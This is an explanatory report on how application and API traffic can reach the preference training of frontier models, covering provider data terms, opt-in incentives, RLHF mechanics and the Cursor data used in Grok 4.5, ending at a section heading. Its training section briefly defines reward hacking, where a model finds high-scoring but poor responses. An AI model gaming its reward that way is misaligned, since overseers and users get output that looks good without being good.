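# How application traffic enters the preference training of frontier AI models

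## How an application's traffic can become training data

Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large AI models. They run their own chat products and also sell access to their models through an API, a programming interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model and receive responses. These other companies, the application operators, make products such as code editors, writing tools and customer-service bots. The people who use those products are the end users, and they may not know which provider's model the product uses. API traffic is all the requests and responses that pass through the interface.

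Model providers use preference training to make a model more likely to give the responses that people, or a model standing in for people, prefer. Several major providers do not train on paid API traffic by default, but these defaults have exceptions, and an application operator can train its own model. Requests from applications may enter preference training and shape how frontier models (the most capable of their time) behave and which values they express. Testing this requires knowing who holds the traffic and where in training it could enter.

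### One request, there and back

When a programmer asks the AI assistant in a code editor to repair a function, the request usually goes first to the operator's server, where the operator adds standing instructions to the model, nearby code and earlier messages. One such editor is Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, according to Smith (2026) in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that requests pass through the company's backend even when users supply their own API key, because the final prompt is assembled there. Cursor's *Privacy and data* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the providers that then receive the prompt and the code around it. The provider therefore receives text from both the end user and the operator.

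Other operators keep little or none of their users' traffic. When someone uses their own API key in the code editor Zed, requests go straight to the model provider and Zed keeps no copy, according to its *Subprocessor List* (2026). DuckDuckGo says it stores prompts from its chat service, Duck.ai, only if a user chooses to share a conversation.

Some operators put a routing service between themselves and the providers so that one connection reaches many models. OpenRouter, one such service, does not store prompts or responses by default, with exceptions for abuse prevention and suspected child sexual abuse material. It keeps metadata on each request, such as its length and how long the answer took, and sorts a small sample of prompts into categories for its usage reports and model rankings.

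The provider that runs the model usually keeps a copy of the traffic for a while. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and some API features store conversations until the customer deletes them. Under zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store inputs and outputs after answering, customer content stays out of those logs. OpenAI has to approve each customer for this, and some features still store content. A provider needs a copy of a request to train on it, but it may keep that copy for a month and use it only to check for abuse.

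Once the response comes back, the application operator usually has the best record of whether it was useful. The editor can record whether the programmer keeps the repaired function, rewrites half of it or deletes it. The provider may see a complaint in a follow-up request, but it won't see the deletion unless the operator reports it.

The contracts follow the same chain. The end user accepts the operator's terms, and the operator accepts the provider's. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bind Anthropic and its customer, which may build products for its own "Users". SpaceXSI, the SpaceX company that was formerly xAI and develops the Grok models, is more explicit. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses rule out any direct contract between the company and an end user, and make the customer liable for what its end users do.

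Under OpenAI's services agreement, the operator of an application decides whether its traffic can be used for training. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI promised not to use customer content to develop or improve its services unless the customer, meaning the operator, explicitly agreed. The operator also had to hold any rights and permissions needed for the inputs. An operator that agrees does so for everyone who uses its product. The data processing addendum from OpenAI (2025), in force since January 2026, treats OpenAI as a processor acting on the customer's instructions. If an end user writes to OpenAI to exercise a legal right over personal data, OpenAI may redirect the request to the customer, and otherwise won't answer it without the customer's written authorization. An end user who wants to know whether a conversation was used for training therefore has to start with the operator.

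A provider gets conversations directly from users of its own chat product. OpenAI, for example, may train on the conversations of individual ChatGPT users who have not opted out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). A provider with a popular chat product can therefore collect real conversations without using its API, so a change in a model that seems to result from live use does not necessarily come from application traffic.

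### From prompts to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes each step of preference training for InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models built on GPT-3. Developers have since changed many parts of the procedure, but the sequence is still the easiest introduction to the subject.

GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, which is different from following instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters and first had them write example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts were requests sent to the API, and the raters made up the others. Training GPT-3 on these prompts and answers produced the starting model for preference training.

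1. The developers sampled prompts from a collection. The mix of requests in such a collection is the prompt distribution.
2. For each prompt, the model generated between four and nine responses.
3. A rater ranked the responses. A ranking of four yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
4. The developers fitted a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, to the comparisons from about 33,000 prompts.
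5. They trained the main model to produce responses to which the reward model gives high scores.

The fourth step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. If the rater chose A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and the adjustment pushes the two scores toward each other. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten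 points to every score would change nothing. The formula also has no term for who made the choice, so when groups of people disagree, a single score has to represent all of them.

In the fifth step, the reward model scores responses without human raters. The model being trained receives a prompt, writes a response and gets that score minus a penalty, which grows as the response becomes more probable under the new model than it was under the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates raters' judgments. A model trained hard to maximise the score can find responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

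Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, uses the same Bradley-Terry assumption but skips the separate reward model and directly trains the model to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Developers can also have a model judge responses, usually against written criteria, and train on its choices as if they were a rater's.

### Prompts, judgments and measurement

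Application traffic could influence this process by supplying the prompts, even if paid raters make every judgment and users' thumbs up and thumbs down are not used. InstructGPT's raters were all contractors, and their judgments determined what counted as a good response. But the roughly 31,000 prompts the model practised on in the fifth step all came from OpenAI's API customers, with no human labels attached.

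Training raises an average score across the sampled prompts, so each kind of request counts in proportion to its share of the sample. If 60 percent of prompts concern code and 2 percent ask for personal advice, a change that raises the score on code by 0.1 and lowers the score on advice by a full point alters the average by 0.06 − 0.02 = +0.04. Training will favour that change even if the judgments behind the scores are flawless. A large model can often treat the two kinds of request differently and improve at both, but when it can't, the prompt mix determines which one improves.

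Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. They compared the results with their own starting model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts. Raters judging responses to API customers' requests preferred the models trained on public tasks only 27 to 30 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this to the mix of tasks. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which are staples of the public collections, made up about 18 percent. That explanation seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the task mix. The training answers also differed, since contractors wrote the starting model's answers while the public collections came with their own, and the test requests came from the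 same source as the starting model's API prompts.

The customer prompts used to train InstructGPT came from the Playground, a web page where people try out OpenAI's models by hand. OpenAI showed them a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed. It used no data from customers running the API in production, which is where end users' requests would be, so InstructGPT doesn't prove that application traffic trained the model. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, so a customer with a million requests could contribute no more prompts than a customer with 200 distinct ones.

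Traffic could also supply the judgments. Users give explicit feedback on purpose, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is inferred from their behaviour, such as keeping or deleting a suggested edit. It is far more plentiful, since every use leaves some, but it is harder to interpret. A programmer may keep an edit because it is right or because nobody checked it. Either kind of feedback lets the user, rather than a hired rater, decide what a good response is. InstructGPT's raters had to guess what the absent writer of a prompt wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could guess wrong. Users know what they wanted, though they may also reward flattery. The contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all cover "feedback" in a separate clause from customer content and give the companies freer use of it. Which clause covers a thumbs up that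 an operator passes along is open to argument.

Traffic can also influence a model without entering a training set, by guiding what developers test and fix. Outsiders would have great trouble detecting this. The InstructGPT team kept some customers' prompts out of training. They used some of these prompts to choose among versions of the starting model, based on which version's answers the reward model scored highest, and used others for the final tests. The prompts used to choose a version affected the finished model even though it never trained on them. Aggregated data can also guide development. SpaceXSI may use anonymised, aggregated data from business customers for any lawful purpose, unless the customer has chosen zero data retention. A count of the tasks people attempt most contains nobody's prompt, but it could help a developer decide what to work on next.

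### Who receives the signal

How far the effects of training spread depends partly on who trains the model. When a model provider trains on application traffic, the effect can reach everyone who uses the model, including people who have never heard of the application. When an application operator trains its own model, as Cursor may do with prompts and editor actions if users switch its privacy setting off, the effect stays within that product. It could spread further if the operator passes data on, sells the model elsewhere, or comes under the same owner as a model provider, as Cursor has.

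A routing service can also get permission to use an application's traffic. OpenRouter gives a 1 percent discount on model usage to customers who let it use their prompts and responses to improve its product. This setting is off by default and applies only to OpenRouter. Each provider it routes to has its own training policy, so a provider can be allowed to train on a request that OpenRouter can't use, or the reverse. Customers can choose whether their requests may go to providers that train on them, with separate settings for paid and free models.

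All of these routes exist in principle, so the effect of application traffic on frontier models depends on how much of it passes the contracts, settings and filters and is used to train or test models. It also depends on whose traffic is used, since people on free tiers, customers who accept a discount and users who never open a settings page may ask for different things than everyone else. Measuring the effect would mean comparing a model's behavior with that of a model that went through the same training without that traffic.

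## What model providers' API terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXSI and the French developer Mistral promise not to train on paying API customers' traffic by default. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, makes no such promise. Apart from their exceptions, the five promises rule out training on nearly all paid application traffic. Most of the exceptions involve either free access or a customer who agrees to share data, often in return for something.

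### The current terms

OpenAI sets its default for training on API data in its services agreement. *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, an OpenAI help page from about August 2026, describes the same default. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, override the agreement where the two conflict, but their API section covers copyright claims and synthetic voices and does not change the training default. OpenAI has no separate rule for unpaid API use, and customers need a positive account balance to use its models.

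Anthropic has the same default for its commercial products, including the API, according to *About the Development Partner Program*, a help page from about September 2025. The only exception on that page is the program itself, which covers one product.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March 23, treat paid and unpaid use differently. Under these terms, Google doesn't use paying customers' prompts or responses to improve its products, but logs them for a limited time to catch violations of its usage policy and to meet legal duties. On the unpaid tier, Google uses prompts and responses to develop its products and "machine learning technologies", including the operator's standing instructions to the model and any files sent with a request. Human reviewers may read and annotate this material after Google disconnects it from the customer's account, API key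 and project. Reward models learn from annotations of this kind, though the terms don't specify what the annotations are for. The terms still appear to be current. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists an edit to the page on August 27, but Google had only replaced one product announcement with another.

In its business terms, last updated on October 27, 2026, SpaceXSI promises not to use customer data to train any AI system or develop any new product, but the promise is "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". A notice from the company or a setting in the customer's account could therefore allow training. The company used similar wording when it was called xAI. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of January 2025, it wrote that it did not train on customer data "without notice".

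Mistral generally doesn't train on business customers' data, but ConductAtlas' *Training Data License and Opt-Out Carve-Outs* lists five exceptions in its commercial terms. They include feedback, free subscriptions and some paid ones whose users haven't opted out, and experimental models that Mistral calls Labs Models. ConductAtlas' *Labs Models Training Opt-Out Carve-Out* says that opting out of training on Mistral's other products doesn't cover Labs Models, and that the customer has to activate zero data retention separately. An operator that tries a Labs Model could therefore share its users' requests without changing any setting. In August 2026, Mistral added the "coding environment" to its definition of customer data, which ConductAtlas reads as expanding what Mistral can train on where an exception applies. Mistral revised the terms again on September 25, and ConductAtlas reports that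 customers now have fewer grounds for objecting to future changes.

Mistral's treatment of free API use is less clear. ConductAtlas' *Default Model Training Opt-Out* describes training by default on free accounts and some subscriptions to Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot. BAA Atlas' *Does Mistral Le Chat train on your data?*, another third-party summary, reports that Mistral never trains on API data unless the customer opts in. That can't be the whole rule, given the exception for Labs Models.

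In its API terms, DeepSeek neither promises to keep API traffic out of training nor claims a specific right to use it (DeepSeek, 2025). The terms date from January 20, 2025, and the company still published them in June 2026. They supplement DeepSeek's general terms of use, under which the company may use inputs and outputs to "provide, maintain, operate, develop or improve" its services and the technology behind them, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *DeepSeek* (2025). The general terms limit this use to de-identified data and "a minimal extent", according to the blogger cncsmonster in *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*. The blogger found an opt-out switch in DeepSeek's chat product but none for the API, and rated the status of API data as unclear. The clause on using inputs and outputs probably applies to API traffic, since the API terms supplement the general terms and don't override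 it.

| Provider and date of terms | Paid API default | Unpaid API default | Ways to opt in | Human review | Regional exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (agreement, May 2025; help page, about August 2026) | No training | No separate rule; use needs a positive balance | Owner switches on sharing of feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, or all inputs and outputs | Not specified for shared data | None to the default |
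| Anthropic (help page, about September 2025) | No training | No separate rule | Administrator joins the Development Partner Program, for Claude Code only | Not specified | None stated |
| Google (March 23, 2026) | No use to improve products | Use to improve products and machine learning | None stated for paid use; unpaid use brings permission with it | Reviewers may read and annotate unpaid traffic | In the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, paid data terms cover free use too |
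| SpaceXSI (October 27, 2026) | No training, subject to notices and customer settings | No separate rule | Customer settings; an earlier offer of credits seems to have ended | Not specified | None stated |
| Mistral (September 25, 2026) | No training, with five exceptions | Unclear for the API; free subscriptions need an opt-out | Using Labs Models without zero data retention; sending feedback | Unclear | Unclear |
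| DeepSeek (January 20, 2025) | No promise; general terms appear to allow use | No separate rule | No API switch either way | Not specified | None stated |

The EEA is the European Economic Area: the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

Even a firm default against training on customer data may not cover feedback. Mistral's feedback clause is especially broad because it covers the associated data and outputs as well as the customer's comments. Google lists "direct communications and feedback" from paying customers among the data governed by its ordinary privacy policy, outside its promise about prompts and responses. At OpenAI, an organisation can let its members share feedback from the Playground. Members can then use a thumbs-down button to send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. Similarly, when a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training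 rates a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

### How the defaults changed

Since March 1, 2023, when it released the ChatGPT API, OpenAI has required customers to opt in before it uses their API data for improvement. Until then, it could use the data unless they opted out. Gizmodo (2023) quoted the company's acknowledgement that earlier data from customers who hadn't opted out "may have been used for improvement". The new policy also limited data retention to 30 days. TechCrunch (2023) presented the change as a response to complaints from developers and users. A forum post, *Data privacy and GPT3 fine-tuning*, reproduces the policy, which applied to models in general and not only to the new API.

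In an older, undated version of its *Business terms*, OpenAI promised not to use customer content to develop or improve its services. The terms made no exception for customers who agreed, even though OpenAI had announced that customers could opt in. The May 2025 agreement added that exception.

OpenAI did its InstructGPT research while the opt-out rule was still in force, so its general policy seems to have allowed the team to use more than the Playground prompts it used.

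Google made a comparable change a year later. The March 20 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) gave Google the same rights over any content that developers submitted, whether or not they paid. Human reviewers could read this content, and Google told developers not to submit anything sensitive, confidential or personal. On May 2, Google introduced separate terms for paid and free use. It would no longer use paid prompts and responses to improve its products, but the old rule still applied to free use.

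Google has since changed which use counts as paid. In May 2024, a service counted as paid when Google was charging for it, and direct use of AI Studio, Google's web page for trying out Gemini models, counted as unpaid. Under the 2026 terms, AI Studio counts as paid even when it is free to use, as long as the user's account has access to a project with active billing or belongs to a business on Google Workspace. API use counts as paid only if it runs through a project with active billing. Two developers can therefore type the same prompt into the same free page under different data terms. The date of the terms also matters because Google changes the wording often. Its *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists at least six versions from 2025.

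Both changes excluded API traffic from training by default. Anthropic's consumer terms, by contrast, became more permissive in August 2025, when the company asked Free, Pro and Max users to choose whether it could train on their new chats and coding sessions. Its commercial terms, which cover the API, did not change.

### Free tokens, credits and discounts

In December 2024 OpenAI began giving free daily use to organisations that share their API inputs and outputs. It planned to end the offer on April 30, 2025, but in *Good News! Extended* it removed the end date and promised 30 days' notice before closing the offer. The August 2026 help page still describes the offer, which covers models up to the GPT-5.6 series.

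OpenAI measures the allowance in tokens, short pieces of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. An eligible organisation in the higher usage tiers gets up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. In the two lowest tiers the figures are 250,000 and 2.5 million. The yearly maximum is:

- higher tiers: (1 million + 10 million) × 365 = 4.015 billion tokens
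- lower tiers: (0.25 million + 2.5 million) × 365 = about 1 billion tokens

Few organisations will hit these figures exactly, because OpenAI charges in full for any request that would cross the daily limit. A customer that has used 975,000 of its million tokens pays for all of a 30,000-token request.

The limit applies only to the free tokens. Once an owner turns sharing on for a project, all of that project's inputs and outputs go to OpenAI for possible use in training, including those the customer pays for. Suppose an application sends 200 million tokens a day through one of the smaller models. About 10 million are free, the customer pays the normal price for the other 190 million, and OpenAI receives all 200 million. Multiplying the limit by the number of participants, which isn't public, would not give an upper bound on what OpenAI collects.

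This is a lot of data by the standards of early preference training. If a request and its response total 1,000 tokens on average, one organisation using its full free quota would produce 11,000 exchanges a day. In three days it would exceed the roughly 31,000 prompts used in InstructGPT's final training stage. OpenAI might not want them all, because one application's requests tend to resemble each other and developers may discard near-duplicates, as the InstructGPT team did. Still, a modest number of participants could supply plenty of application traffic if OpenAI wants to use it.

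The offer saves small developers a larger share of their bill. A developer whose application stays within the quota pays nothing for its ordinary requests, while the 200-million-token application saves about 5 percent. The offer appears only in the settings of accounts that OpenAI has made eligible, and enterprise customers and those with zero data retention can't share inputs and outputs at all. So the traffic that arrives this way probably comes disproportionately from small and medium-sized developers.

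OpenAI also rewards customers for sharing evaluation and fine-tuning data. Customers who share evaluations, which are sets of test prompts with a method for grading the answers, get up to seven free runs a week. Those who share data from reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model is trained further on a customer's own material and a grader scores its attempts, pay less to use the resulting model. This data could be more useful to OpenAI than ordinary traffic because it can include the customer's own standard for a good answer. OpenAI says shared data helps it identify usage patterns, measure model quality, and inform later evaluation and training, though only the last of these would put the data into a training set.

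Anthropic's Development Partner Program is much narrower. An organisation that joins shares its sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when they run through Anthropic's own API. Anthropic may train on these sessions and keep them for up to two years. Other API calls are excluded, so if a travel company joins and also runs a customer-service bot on Claude, Anthropic receives its programmers' coding sessions but gets no permission to train on its customers' chats. The help page mentions no payment or discount. The program could affect how Claude writes code for everyone, but it provides little evidence about the influence of applications that other companies build on the API.

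SpaceXSI seems to have no current offer of this kind. Under its old name, xAI, it gave teams $150 a month in credits for sharing their API requests (xAI, *Free Credits Program*). A team had to spend at least $5 before an administrator could opt it in, and it could not leave afterward. Yangmao AI's *Grok API free credits* (2026), a third-party guide to free offers, dates the program's end to May 2025 and advises developers to treat it as over unless their account still shows it. The guide is weak evidence, but the October 2026 terms also don't mention the credits. The terms' exception for customer settings would let SpaceXSI bring them back.

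OpenRouter, the routing service from the previous section, offers a 1 percent discount in exchange for permission to use customers' content. A customer who spends $10,000 a month saves $100. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated August 31, give the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use the content of customers who switch on prompt logging, apparently the same setting that earns the discount. The licence covers OpenRouter's own business purposes, not just product improvement, and expressly includes selling the content in anonymised form. A model developer could in principle buy it, so a request could reach the training set of a company that never handled the request. But OpenRouter states that it has never sold or licensed prompt data.

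### Models without a named provider

OpenRouter also lets model providers anonymously test unreleased models on its customers. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), dated September 14, the customer pays nothing and the provider gets the customer's content in return. OpenRouter added this agreement to its main terms in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

Each model's listing on OpenRouter must indicate whether the provider intends to train on the traffic. If so, the provider receives and keeps complete prompts and responses. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a code and forbids the provider from identifying the user, but it doesn't remove personal details that people type into their prompts. OpenRouter may withhold the provider's name at the provider's request, so a customer may know that a company will train on its requests but not which one.

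Major providers have used this kind of test. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes how OpenAI offered OpenRouter an unreleased model for a two-week trial and OpenRouter tried to hide the model's origin. The account concerns April 2025, well before the current agreement. It doesn't establish that OpenAI trained on the traffic, and a company can learn a lot from a trial just by seeing where the model fails.

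The agreement allows a provider to use content to train, evaluate and improve only the stealth model that received it. If the provider later releases that model under its own name, everyone who uses it still gets the results of any preference training on that content.

It is less certain how much traffic from finished applications ends up in these tests. The agreement's definition of "you" includes the operator's own customers, which suggests an operator may put a stealth model inside its product. Yet the attached rules forbid using the models on behalf of third parties unless the agreement expressly permits it. The models can also disappear without notice, which is a good reason not to build a product on one. Most of the traffic probably comes from developers trying out a new model, though they may well try it on real work.

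### Who gives permission

At OpenAI, only an owner of an organisation's account can turn on data sharing. For example, the owner of a language-practice app might choose to share its inputs and outputs in return for free tokens. OpenAI may then train on the learners' conversations, including whatever they have written about their families and jobs. The learners can't see or change this setting, although they could switch training off if they practised in ChatGPT instead.

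An organisation that shares data confirms that it has "the appropriate permissions" for OpenAI to use it. OpenAI's services agreement also requires the organisation to collect the end-user consents that OpenAI needs to deliver the service, but training on a question is a different purpose from answering it, and the confirmation on the sharing page covers training. OpenAI tells customers not to share sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, which is hard for an operator to guarantee when its users can type anything. OpenAI also takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data before training.

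An owner can limit sharing to selected projects. A careful operator might share its internal tests but not its live product, and would get free tokens only for the tests. So even if you knew how many organisations had opted in, you could not tell how many end users' data they share.

Other providers also make the operator responsible. SpaceXSI requires its customers to guarantee that they have every necessary consent. OpenRouter requires a similar guarantee in its stealth agreement, which specifically covers training. DeepSeek requires developers to explain their data practices to end users and to get consent, or have another legal basis, before passing on personal information. Anthropic does more to inform people in its program, since every member of a participating organisation learns that the organisation has joined. But those members are employees using Claude Code, who are easier to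 reach than the customers of another company's application.

Google's unpaid tier has no setting for turning data sharing on or off. A developer who builds an application without active billing has already accepted terms under which Google can use the application's traffic. The developer may choose the tier for its price without noticing that the choice also affects users' data. Google tells developers not to submit personal information to the unpaid tier, so an operator that follows the terms shouldn't use it for a service in which people discuss their private lives.

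Permission to use data is often harder to withdraw than to give. OpenAI's customers can stop sharing at any time, and organisations can leave Anthropic's program at any time, but Anthropic may keep the sessions it already has for up to two years. OpenRouter's licences for prompt logging and stealth models are irrevocable. Leaving also doesn't change a model that has already been trained on the data. An end user who objects six months later might persuade the operator to change the setting, but that would affect only future requests.

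### Google's rule for Europe

Google's terms contain two rules for the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, one based on where the application's users are and the other on where the developer is.

Operators must use paid services when they offer an application to users in these places. A developer in Brazil who offers an application in France has to use the paid tier, and Google may not use the French users' prompts to improve its products. If the developer offers the application only in Brazil, the developer can use the unpaid tier, and Google can train on the traffic.

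A developer in one of these places gets the paid data terms for everything, including free use of AI Studio and the free API quota. Someone in Berlin can therefore test an idea without paying or contributing data, but needs the paid tier to publish the application in Germany.

Neither rule appeared in the May 2024 terms, so Google added them later. If operators comply, Google's unpaid traffic should contain very few requests from European end users. But an operator that ignores the first rule, or doesn't realise that its website is available in Europe, could still send European users' requests through the unpaid tier. The terms contain no exception that would stop Google from using those requests, unless the developer is also in Europe.

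### Permission and actual use

Terms that allow a company to train on certain traffic don't prove that it does. OpenRouter has the right to sell some customers' prompts but says it never has. Google may use unpaid traffic to "provide, improve, and develop" its products, which could mean fixing a slow server, testing a new safety filter or training the next Gemini model. None of the terms specifies how many prompts reached a training set, which stage of training used them or how much weight they received, and companies seldom volunteer these details. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on disclosure, gave DeepSeek a zero in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* for reporting which usage data it trains on.

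A promise not to train on API traffic is better evidence of what a provider does than a permission to train on it. A company that breaks such a promise risks lawsuits and the loss of business customers, many of whom would not send it their code or their clients' documents without the promise. Since the major providers can get conversations from their own chat products and from customers who agree to share, secretly training on excluded API traffic would be a large risk for a fairly small gain. Such traffic is therefore unlikely to be a major source of preference data at the five companies that make this promise.

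The contracts limit how much a customer could recover, though. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement generally limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which might include knowingly training on a customer's content without permission, but it does apply to ordinary breaches of confidentiality. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral removed an exception for breaches of confidentiality from its own limit in August 2026. DeepSeek limits its total liability to 12 months of fees, so a customer with a 12-month bill of $500 could recover at most $500, whatever happened to its users' data.

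Customers also have little means of checking. OpenAI will give them a copy of its independent audit reports once a year on request, but these audits cover its security policies and controls. A customer could not necessarily tell from a clean report whether its users' requests had stayed out of a training run.

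## What applications do with their users' data

A provider's promise not to train on API traffic binds only the provider. The application operator has its own terms for the same requests, and can train a model on them, pass them to a business partner, or sell the company to a model developer. Coding assistants are the best-documented examples, because GitHub and Cursor have both announced that they train models on customers' work.

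### GitHub Copilot's new default

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts repositories, which store a software project's files and usually their change history. It also sells Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers programmers' questions. On March 25, 2026, GitHub announced that it would train its AI models on Copilot interactions from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The change took effect on April 24. It does not apply to Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise, or to work in enterprise-owned repositories.

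The new default applied to existing users as well as new ones. People who had already told GitHub not to collect their data for product improvement stayed opted out. Everyone else on the three plans had 30 days to opt out before collection began.

GitHub can collect both prompts and judgments under this policy. The prompts come with the code around the user's cursor, comments, file names, the structure of the repository and the way the user moves through it. The judgments include explicit feedback (thumbs up or thumbs down) and implicit feedback (which outputs the user accepted or modified). If a programmer accepts a suggested function and rewrites its last three lines, GitHub has both the model's version and the corrected one. That pair could be used directly for preference training, although GitHub doesn't specify which training methods it uses.

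The policy excludes the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning files in storage. But Copilot has to read some of those files when their owner asks it for help, and whatever it reads counts as interaction data. An owner who uses Copilot every day could contribute much of a private project in small pieces.

GitHub may share the data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* states that affiliates may use shared data to develop AI, and that a user's opt-out applies to them too. Microsoft develops its own AI models, so a Copilot Pro user's request might go to an outside provider that has promised not to train on it and still become training data for Microsoft.

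Over the previous year, GitHub had already started training on the interactions of employees at Microsoft, its parent company, and it planned to add those of its own employees.

### Cursor's terms

Cursor doesn't train on users' data when they have a setting called Privacy Mode turned on, and its zero-data-retention agreements stop model providers from storing or training on that data. However, a provider may keep a conversation that sets off its abuse detectors. A few models also require data retention, and Cursor leaves them off until an administrator approves them. When people use their own API keys, the agreements don't apply and their data falls under the provider's policy. Teams get Privacy Mode by default, and their administrators can prevent members from turning it off.

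When Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them. Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks, which run models for Cursor, may also temporarily store inputs and outputs to improve their systems' performance.

Cursor may also share prompts and "limited telemetry" (technical data about use) with the provider of whichever model the user picks. Accounts created before October 15, 2025 are exempt, even if their settings are identical to those of newer accounts. A provider has to receive a prompt to answer it, so "share" presumably means something more, such as letting the provider keep the prompt or use it for its own purposes.

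Cursor described its practice more narrowly to users of Slack, a workplace messaging service where people can assign tasks to Cursor from a chat. According to *Cursor*, the app's page in Slack's directory, when Privacy Mode is off the company may store limited usage and code data to improve its features "but never for third-party training". The page lists xAI, later renamed SpaceXSI, among the outside companies whose models Cursor used.

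### From Cursor to Grok

On April 21, 2026, SpaceX and Cursor announced that they would work together on training models. SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year and agreed to pay $10 billion for the collaboration if it didn't, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). In its own announcement, Cursor presented the deal as a way to train the larger models it had lacked the hardware for, using xAI's Colossus data centre, and didn't mention its users' data.

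The first big result was Grok 4.5, released on July 8, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI (another former name of SpaceXSI). Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reported that the company claimed better scores than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, but not better than those of its competitors' largest and latest models. That puts Grok 4.5 close to the frontier.

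Grok 4.5's training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" from real interactions between developers and AI agents, according to Cursor's launch page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*. In the model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and limits, SpaceXAI referred to "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data" meant to improve coding and agentic performance. Both companies have therefore confirmed that data from Cursor helped train a model that anyone could get directly from SpaceXAI without ever having used Cursor.

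This happened five weeks before SpaceX owned Cursor. A partnership was enough.

The amount of data is large. Two trillion tokens, the least that "trillions" could mean, is about what 500 organisations could send OpenAI in a year if each used all the free tokens it offers in return for sharing data. The amount of distinct text may be much smaller, because a coding agent often sends the same files to the model again at each step of a task, and Cursor doesn't specify whether its figure includes these repeats.

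It is less clear that any of this was preference training. Cursor describes a broad training mix and then "adds reinforcement learning on difficult, realistic problems". The recorded sessions seem to belong to that mix, where a model learns by predicting the next piece of text. A model trained this way can pick up the habits of the programmers and agents in the recordings without anyone scoring its responses. Cursor might also have selected sessions that went well, which would bring in users' judgments indirectly, but neither company has described how it selected sessions.

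In a public summary of Grok 4.5's training data, xAI (2026) answered yes when asked whether it had used data from people's interactions with the model, and whether it had used data from their interactions with its other services. The accompanying description refers to interactions with Grok. Cursor was still a separate company, so the question about xAI's own services may not have covered it.

The joint training seems at odds with the statement on the Slack page, but it doesn't establish that Cursor broke a promise. The page has no date and covers only one way of using Cursor. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, so it could reasonably count the model among "our models" in its general terms. "Third-party training" might mean only that Cursor wouldn't give data to another company for that company's separate use. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the training set included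 any data from Slack users. Still, a customer who had read the Slack page would probably not have expected Cursor's data to help build a model that xAI sells.

This case refutes the idea that application data never reaches models near the frontier. The evidence is the word of both companies involved, which had no obvious reason to invent a practice that could upset customers. They did have a reason to make the data sound impressive, so the size and value of the contribution are less certain than its existence. The case also doesn't show how common such arrangements are. Cursor already trained its own models, badly needed computing power and had a partner with an option to acquire it, and few operators are in that position. Other companies, though, may use their customers' data without advertising it. Neither company has compared Grok 4.5 with the same model trained without Cursor's data,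 so the effect on the model's code, let alone on the values it expresses, is unknown.

### The acquisition and OpenAI's response

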